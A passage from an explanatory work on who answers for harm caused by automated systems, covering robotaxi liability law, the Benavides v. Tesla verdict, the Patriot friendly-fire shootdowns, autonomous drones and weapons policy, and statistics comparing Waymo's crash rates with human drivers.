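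The British protection covers only cars that the government has authorised to drive without human monitoring. A person who has to watch a partly automated car still has an ordinary driver's responsibility, although people are bad at this kind of watching. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the legal scholars William Widen and Philip Koopman call this the "awkward middle" between a human driver and a computer driver. The same article describes a proposal by Omri Rachum-Twaig and Ronen Perl to create a separate legal role of "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the car had supplied adequate alerts and information. That would be fairer than holding supervisors to the standard of someone who had been steering, though courts would have to decide how much warning was adequate.

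The law firm Ashfords writes in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* that a company can be criminally liable under the Act if it gives false safety information that leads to death or serious injury. The company must also name an individual responsible for the information it gives regulators. If Cruise had been under such a rule in 2023, investigators would have known who was responsible for telling them that the pedestrian had been dragged.

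The sections protecting the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act passed in May 2024, and the government has been aiming to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027.

### European rules for robots as products

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. Makers must design the systems to log events automatically and to let a person understand their limits, override them and stop them. An organisation that uses one must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a hospital with a surgical robot could not appoint whoever was on duty without checking that they qualified.

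These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as surgical robots. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments supported those dates in 2026. So a hospital buying a surgical robot in December 2026 doesn't yet have to meet the duties.

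The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to self-driving road vehicles only indirectly, although the Wissenschaftliche Dienste describe self-driving systems as high-risk under the Act, with strict documentation duties for their makers. The EU's vehicle approval rules govern these vehicles, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it next writes such rules.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, covers robots on farms and building sites. Where an autonomous mobile machine needs supervision, its maker must provide a way for a supervisor to receive information and warnings from a distance, and the machine must not run while this function is off. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, and must be able to see its surroundings directly or through a camera. A supervisor with so few options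 can't give the kind of wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus. However, the regulation covers how the machine is built and doesn't settle who pays if it injures a worker.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if the maker was careful. The directive settles a long dispute by counting software as a product. It also helps people who would find it excessively hard to prove a defect because the technology is complex. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste reported in May 2026 that Germany's version was still a ministry draft.

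Suppose nurse 32's screen showed the old prescription because its software failed to fetch the new one. If the nursing service bought the software after that date, the patient could claim from the software's maker. If the nursing service had switched off the updates, the software would have worked as designed, and the patient would need to show that the nursing service was careless. Liability is harder to settle when a company sells a robot together with remote assistance. The directive covers digital services that a product needs to function, but it's unclear whether one wrong answer from a human assistant would make such a service defective.

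### Markey's investigation and California's rules

The United States has no federal standard for remote staff. Senator Markey sent his 14 questions to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of its assistants worked in the Philippines. A report by Markey's office later found that about half of Waymo's assistants were overseas and needed only a local driving licence. All of Motional's remote staff held an American licence, except a few who could not get one because of a physical disability.

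When the report came out on 31 March, Markey urged NHTSA to investigate the whole industry. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also promised a bill that would set standards for transmission delay and for remote assistants' location and qualifications, and would require companies to report more. No federal law on remote assistance seems to have followed by early December 2026.

The reporting requirement would probably be the most useful part, because it could let outsiders calculate assistants' error rates. The case for a rule on location is weaker. The assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the error. Such a ban would make it easier for American courts to question an assistant, and Germany's rule for remote drivers may have the same advantage. An American licence would show that an assistant had at some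 point learned when to stop for a school bus.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had to let it go because they could not ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but the department can restrict a company's permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway rides in November.

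The state's rules on testing driverless cars have long required remote staff to have training and the right class of driving licence. They were written for a "remote operator" who monitors the car, a description that fits poorly with an assistant who only answers questions. The department therefore drafted rules in 2025 that treat remote drivers, who can steer, separately from remote assistants, who advise.

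### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but McGee had to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

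Tesla had usually blamed the driver in such cases. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that *Benavides* was the first such case with a victim who was neither in the car nor responsible for supervising it. Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial because a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

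McGee had already settled with both families and was not a defendant. He testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and that no car at the time would have prevented the crash. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive.

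News reports give the verdict as either $329 million or $243 million, depending on whether they include McGee's share of the compensation. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* gives the larger figure, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and about $129 million in compensation. Tesla had to pay only its own 33 percent of the compensation, about $42.6 million, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides into $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. With the punitive damages, Tesla owed about $243 million.

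McGee's share of the compensation would have been about $86 million. A private driver is very unlikely to have paid that much in a settlement, and Florida law did not let the families collect the shortfall from Tesla. Dividing the fault may be fair to the defendants, but it can leave victims without full compensation when the person most at fault has little money. Under Germany's no-fault rule, the keeper's insurer would have owed all of the families' provable losses up to the limit, although German courts award far smaller sums for suffering and no punitive damages.

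The punitive damages are also the clearest sign that the jury blamed the company. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so a careful company with a defective product would not have to pay them.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the business lobby's page on the case. The Chamber argues that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. But if matching competitors were always enough to avoid liability, no company would have a legal reason to be the first to install a better check on drivers' attention.

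The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also supported Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court multiplied Tesla's own share of the compensation by three, the company's total would fall to about $170 million, but the division of fault would stay the same.

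The 33 percent is one jury's judgment, and another jury could have chosen 10 or 60. But the jury had to consider the supervisor and the designer together and could find fault with both. In the Tempe case, the criminal court dealt only with the operator.

### One mistake in three countries

The driverless taxi from the earlier example is behind the broken-down lorry and proposes crossing the solid line. A supervisor employed by the taxi company approves without noticing a cyclist in the oncoming lane. The car detects her too late, hits her and breaks her hip. The taxi company also built the car's driving software.

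| | Germany | UK, once the Act is fully in force | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | The company, if she proves negligence or a defect, or if it settles |
| Who could face punishment? | The supervisor, for negligently injuring her; the company, through fines or loss of approval | Mainly the company, through fines or loss of its authorisation or licence | Mainly the company, through limits on its permit |
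| Who must explain? | The keeper, who has to provide data and the supervisor's name | The company, including the individual it nominated; state inspectors can also investigate | The company, to regulators and, if she sues, to her lawyers |

The cyclist gets compensation most easily in Germany and the UK. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when a car that was driving itself causes an accident. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In California, an employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so she would not need to collect from the supervisor personally. She would still have to prove that somebody was negligent or that the car was defective, and she would want the record of what the supervisor saw to help prove it.

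The supervisor is most exposed to prosecution in Germany. Criminal law there applies to people, not companies, and the road traffic act lists duties that a prosecutor could accuse the supervisor of neglecting. An American prosecutor could also charge a supervisor in a serious enough case. In the UK, the supervisor isn't the driver and the company answers for the driving, so a prosecution of the supervisor for careless driving seems unlikely.

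If the supervisor had steered the car remotely, the German presumption of fault would apply, but the British insurance rule would not, because the car would no longer have been driving itself. In Britain, the cyclist would then have to show that someone drove carelessly, which could add months to her claim. It would otherwise make little difference to her whether the supervisor had clicked "approve" or turned a wheel.

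### Whether paying is enough

Strict liability like that of the German keeper works best in the accidents that worried Matthias, where a robot does harm although everyone took reasonable care. The victim gets paid without having to find the cause in a learning system. Strict liability can also protect supervisors, because under the German rule a keeper can't avoid paying by blaming them. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the families had to prove that Autopilot was defective, and Tesla blamed the driver.

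The rule is less good at making the right company pay. The German keeper may be a small bus operator that bought its vehicles and couldn't have found a flaw in their software. Its insurer can try to recover the money from the maker, but according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. The company that could have prevented the crash may then pay nothing. This problem matters less for a company like Waymo, which both develops the driving system and runs the service.

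Philosophers could object that even the right company may pay without accepting any moral responsibility. Suppose a software flaw in a company's cars injures five people a year, and each claim costs €200,000. The company will replace the cars in two years, so it expects to pay €2 million in claims, while correcting the flaw would cost €3 million. A company that considered only the money would leave the flaw alone. The victims would be fully compensated, but they could fairly say that the company had knowingly let them be injured. Punitive damages and the loss of a permit are better responses to that conduct, but they depend on someone finding out what the company knew.

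A settlement can make a public finding of responsibility less likely. Autoblog reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. If Tesla had accepted it, the families would have been paid sooner, but no jury would have decided whether Autopilot's design was partly to blame. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, and most of what the public knows about Uber's decisions comes from the NTSB.

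Injured people need not wait for money until someone has settled the moral question. Legislators could require automatic payment and, separately, require an individual with access to the records to explain every serious injury publicly. Punishment should still depend on what each person knew and could have done. The patient who received a double dose would get compensation straight away from the nursing service or its insurer. The manager responsible for prescription data would have to explain why the screen was out of date. Nurse 32, who made a reasonable decision with the information on the screen, would have nothing to fear from the payment or the explanation.

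## Tasks in which waiting for a person defeats the purpose

A medicine robot can keep its box locked while it waits for a nurse, but a warship under missile attack has no safe way to wait, because the missile will hit if approval to fire comes too late. The demand for meaningful human control arose over weapons, which are also the machines that people find hardest to keep under their control.

### Too fast, cut off or too many at once

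Many warships carry a radar-guided gun called Phalanx as a last defence against missiles, and in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at them by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, crosses the gun's range of roughly 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. One flying three times as fast crosses it in less than two. Drivers needed 2.7 seconds on average to take over an automated car. If a sailor took as long to approve each burst, the approval might come in time against the slower missile but not against the faster one. The crew therefore makes its decision earlier, when it switches the gun to automatic.

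A robot can also lose contact with its supervisor. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the pilot cannot send it instructions, even with plenty of time to decide.

Sometimes there are too many decisions for a person to make in time. If 30 drones reach a base within two minutes and an officer needs 15 seconds to judge each one, the officer can judge only eight. The same overload can occur before anyone fires. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its analysts were required to check each target independently. A US House committee has similar worries and wants the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to cover mission planning as well, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and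 Planning*.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Its crew can either approve each shot or let the system fire automatically unless they stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

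A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. They covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and taught them little about false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

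A day later, an American F-16 pilot received a radar-lock warning and fired at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot unit near the road to Baghdad detected a false ballistic missile track. Interference between neighbouring Patriot radars had probably created it, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. The commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so it fired two interceptors as soon as the launchers were available. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, although his aircraft was identifying itself correctly.

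Nobody in that unit had to decide to shoot. The last human decision was to make the launchers ready, which in that mode had the same effect as an order to fire. Investigators who asked only who had approved the launch would have missed that decision.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That might suit a war with heavy missile attacks, but in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units dealt with nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have issued about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones, nearly a third of the total.

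The task force recommended giving operators more control, but more time alone would have done little to help the crew that shot down the Tornado, because almost everything they knew came from the system that had made the error. The people who set the criteria, or who sent the battery to war without its communications, had months to make their decisions. The task force also noted that training exercises had repeatedly exposed the weakness in identifying friendly aircraft, and was puzzled that nobody had secured a proper fix. Judged by what each group could have foreseen and done differently, the case against those who prepared the system is much stronger than the case against the crew.

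### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming is the usual obstacle to supervision. The pilot of a small explosive drone steers by live video from its camera. Near the target, jammers may drown out the radio signal, and the drone can also lose the signal by dipping behind a building. The pilot then loses the video in the last few hundred metres, when they need it most.

Terminal guidance is the common remedy for a lost link. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone finds the same shape in each new image and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link fails, the drone continues to the vehicle by itself. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on such weapons argues in War on the Rocks that the war showed why armies need AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

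The most quoted figures come from a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. On average, a unit uses nearly seven drones per successful attack at a 15 percent success rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

These figures come from field reports, not a trial. Nobody has published a comparison using the same pilots against the same kinds of target and the same jamming, and units may have saved the better drones for their better pilots. The baseline success rate is also uncertain. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian piloted drones failed to reach their targets. If 20 to 40 percent were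 already getting through, the gain would be about two to four times, whereas Bondar's ranges allow as much as eight. Both sides also change their jamming and radios constantly, so figures from early 2025 may not hold for the end of 2026. The figures also don't include how often a guided drone hit something the pilot had not chosen.

Both armies also counter jamming by flying drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Jammers can't disrupt the signal in the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. Still, an army that says jamming forced it to give up human control should explain why a fibre link would not have worked.

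Letting a drone finish an attack alone has a precedent in artillery. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds. An artillery shell can be in the air for longer than that, and the gunners can't call it back. If the drone hits the truck that the pilot marked, the pilot is responsible for choosing it, as a gunner would be.

Unlike a shell, however, the drone may lose the truck behind smoke and pick up a similar one, and then the pilot's choice no longer explains what the drone hit. The drone will also follow the truck into a crowded market, whereas a shell lands roughly where the gunners aimed. The designer could make the drone abandon the attack when the match becomes doubtful or the truck leaves a set area. Some attacks that would have succeeded would then fail, and somebody would have to decide how many such failures to accept.

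If a drone loses its link and then searches for a new target, no person has chosen what it will hit. A 2012 American policy required that, when communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft be unable to attack any target that an authorised operator had not selected.

### Deciding before the launch

For weapons that choose their own targets, the usual solution is for a commander to limit in advance what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions, as in the last of the six arrangements described earlier. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended such limits, along with bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

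A narrow limit on one aspect of a weapon's use, such as its targets, can make up for a loose limit on another, such as its time in the air. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area and dives onto radars. WJLTA's *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (2021), from a student law journal's blog, notes that it can loiter for up to two and a half hours. A city may change in that time from what the commander last saw. But few civilians own an air-defence radar, so the restriction to radars does much to protect them, unless the enemy has placed one beside a hospital.

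Tanks are harder. Suppose a drone may attack any tank on a stretch of road, and its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If no real tank turns up first, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle depends on how many pass:

| Road | Time allowed | Civilian vehicles | Chance of a wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 vehicles an hour | 30 minutes | 100 | 10% |
| 200 vehicles an hour | 2.5 hours | 500 | 39% |
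| 2 vehicles an hour | 2.5 hours | 5 | 0.5% |

Here the choice of road matters more than the time limit. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they may not be. If the software mistakes a tractor with a long boom for a tank, it may do so every time. A commander who relied on the average error rate would then badly underestimate the number of mistakes at harvest time, when more of these tractors are on the road.

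States have written testable limits of this kind into law before. Landmines, for example, attack without anyone choosing the victim. A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires that at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines still works after 120 days.

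### Whether the person who set the limits can answer for the result

A commander who sends the tank-hunting drone does not know which vehicle it will hit, but can know the kind of target, the likely traffic and the error rate. Not knowing the exact vehicle isn't enough to remove the commander's responsibility, just as people who lay a minefield are responsible for it without knowing who will set it off.

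If the commander knew about the 39 percent and launched anyway, the commander chose to run the risk that killed the driver. If the testers measured the error rate in a desert and reported it as though it held everywhere, much of the blame is theirs, although a commander who never asked where they had tested the software is still partly to blame. Ignorance on both sides would produce the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which the people who understand the weapon are not the ones who expect to answer for it.

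The hardest case is when conditions change after launch. Suppose the road was empty when the commander looked, but twenty minutes later several hundred families start driving down it to escape the fighting. Without a working link, nobody can call the drone back, and the commander's decision rests on information that is no longer true. The time limit should therefore depend on how long the last observation can be trusted rather than on battery life. That might be a few minutes in a town, or hours at sea far from shipping lanes.

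The law of war also requires a commander to consider, before an attack, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A person can make that judgement about one marked truck by looking, but if a drone may hit any of ten trucks over two hours, the commander has to make it for all ten beforehand, including the one that will be passing a school. If the commander can't say that the attack would be acceptable at the worst of those moments, the limits set for the drone are too wide.

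The person who made the earlier decision can therefore be responsible for the result, but only within fairly narrow bounds. Phalanx usually stays within them, because very little other than a missile flies low and fast at a ship. The automatic mode that killed Lieutenant White did not, because nobody had foreseen that the radars would show a nonexistent missile.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

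The United States has had a policy on these weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so most drones with terminal guidance are semi-autonomous. According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon site, the aim is still for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

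The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon. Exemptions from review include some supervised systems for defending bases and ships. Lawfare reports that some leaders inside the department nevertheless saw the review as a de facto barrier to building autonomous weapons.

The word "appropriate" lets one rule cover both a gun that has five seconds and a missile that has an hour. The US government told the UN talks in 2018 that no single level of judgement would suit every weapon. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in a letter to Congress (ARI, 2026) that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote. After a mistaken attack, an inquiry would struggle to show that anyone had broken such a standard.

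The categories also cause problems. Gubrud (2015) objected that semi-autonomous weapons escape the certification, even when they are meant to kill people. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, points out that many existing weapons, such as C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, fit several definitions depending on their mode. Labelling the weapon can therefore mislead, and it would be better to label the mode the crew has chosen.

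In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due in early September, but no new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on guidance for a new command that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed two months earlier.

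In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases over such incidents, and that adversaries might therefore try to trigger them by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. The Patriot cases make his concern more plausible, since they happened without enemy interference.

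*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's attempt to define the standard in a draft defence bill. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, receive enough data about it, and intervene or end the attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also create a store of data on failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the future of the Senate's rules uncertain.

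An inquiry could apply the Senate's list much more easily than the word "appropriate", but the list suits a jammed drone poorly. Nobody can intervene in an attack or take manual control once the link is lost, so a strict reading would forbid terminal guidance in the very situation it is designed for. A loose reading would count a preset rule for breaking off the attack as intervention. Congress would do better to state separately what a weapon may do after it loses its link.

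### New law, existing law and better weapons

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. Those laws govern how people decide on an attack, and a weapon that selects its own targets may leave no person making that decision at the time. Criminal law is also weak here because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who set reasonable limits would therefore rarely be guilty if the weapon hit a civilian bus. The state would still owe reparation for an unlawful attack, but perhaps no individual would be held responsible.

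Russia and other opponents of new rules reply that existing law already covers these weapons. An attack on civilians is illegal whatever carries it out, and so is a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. A poorly defined treaty might also restrict C-RAM, which protects lives, and give an advantage to governments that ignored it. But existing law forbids the bad result without specifying who must have known what before the launch. States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether new weapons are lawful, but they seldom publish the results.

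Others think that more autonomy could save civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, and doesn't act from fear or revenge. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Frightened crew members misread the ship's data and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, when the ship's system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

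The Tornado case supports both sides. The software made the first mistake, which counts against Arkin. But the crew fired partly because they thought a missile was about to hit them, and an uncrewed battery could have waited for the track to change without putting a crew at risk.

Two cases can't show whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians overall. A fair test would give the same scenes to the software and to tired soldiers under time pressure, and count the errors of each. Even a weapon that passed might not reduce civilian deaths, because armies might attack more often if attacks became cheaper and more accurate. If it did reduce them, refusing to use it merely so that there was always somebody to blame would be hard to defend to the people it would have saved. That would be a reason to accept decisions made in advance, but the army would still have to name a commander who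 answers for the limits.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Decisions need consensus, so a single government can block them. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections. Russia had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

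*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a pro-treaty point of view, follows the text through its last night. A clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain. At about two in the morning it had become an instrument to "negotiate, by consensus", with prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia reportedly still objected to that wording. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

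The conference therefore told its group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni's view is defensible if the experts produce definitions and limits that armies can use before any treaty exists. But Russia and the United States can still veto binding rules, as they could before.

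Løvold concludes that governments serious about new rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, and most countries joined their treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia.

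## Deciding when to reduce supervision

An army that sends a drone beyond radio range removes the drone's supervisor in one step, but companies that run robots in peacetime usually reduce supervision gradually. They take the driver out of the car, then send fewer questions to remote staff, and they can put people back if things go badly. Each step removes someone who might have noticed a mistake, so whoever proposes it should have to show that the robot will do at least as well without that person.

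### The lives-saved argument

The strongest reason to remove a supervisor is that the robot may be safer alone, because supervisors sometimes cause accidents. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) describes a Waymo test driver who fell asleep at the wheel, accidentally turned off the self-driving software and crashed. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer led a car to drive past a school bus.

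Suppose a fleet would kill three people a year unsupervised and five supervised. Keeping the supervisors so that somebody could answer for the deaths would mean two more deaths a year. That is a lot of harm to accept for accountability, especially since the people who set the fleet's limits could answer for the deaths anyway.

A broader version of the argument compares robots with human drivers. Waymo estimated that its cars prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days when they were driving about 4 million miles a week. At that rate, keeping the fleet off the road for a year would mean about 45 more such crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expected these vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that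 includes tens of thousands of deaths a year.

The reasoning is sound if the robot is safer without its supervisor. Showing that would require comparing the same robot with and without supervision, but the published crash figures are from a different comparison.

### What the robotaxi figures compare

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In its study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports, judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared Waymo's rate of those crashes with police records for human drivers.

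| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Comparison group | All drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the streets Waymo uses | All drivers in the same urban areas |
| Roads | No freeways | No freeways |
| Crashes worth reporting to police | | 68% fewer (60 to 75%) |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer (79 to 85%) | 81% fewer (68 to 89%) |
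| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer (85 to 99%) | |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. The intervals in Waymo's column are estimates from its published totals, which imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. These intervals treat the human rate as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's comparison uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco drivers, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's rate includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Both adjustments are reasonable, but against the lower rate, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the city would be a reduction of about half instead of 90 percent. That comparison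 would be harsh on Waymo, which has to report minor injuries that a human driver might not.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. This can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, since Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues had only three crashes involving cyclists, and their interval runs from 62 percent fewer than human drivers to 269 percent more.

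Another difficulty, Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), is that the software changes constantly, so many of the miles were driven on earlier versions. The results have been fairly stable, though. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a Waymo comparison at 7.1 million miles that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes, close to the figure at 271 million miles.

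There is good evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. This supports taking the driver out of the car, but not removing the remote assistants, because they were on duty throughout. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to grow safely. A company that wanted to remove the assistants would need to compare the decisions its cars make with and without the assistants' answers.

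### How many miles without a death

Deaths are rare enough that a good record can mean very little. If a fleet has r fatal crashes per mile on average, the chance of driving m miles without one is

e^(−rm)

If a fleet has r fatal crashes per mile on average, the chance that it drives m miles without one falls to 5 percent when rm is about 3. A fleet that has driven m miles with no fatal crash can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is below 3/m. To support a claimed rate of r, a company needs 3/r miles without a fatal crash.

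In the human data that Teoh and colleagues used, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles.

| Claim | Miles needed with no fatal crash |
|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 136 million |
| Half the human rate | 272 million |
| A fifth of the human rate | 680 million |

At 4 million miles a week, the last of these would take more than three years. A company that tested 100 cars for 20,000 miles each would cover 2 million miles. If nobody died over that distance, the company would still know almost nothing about how often its cars cause deaths.

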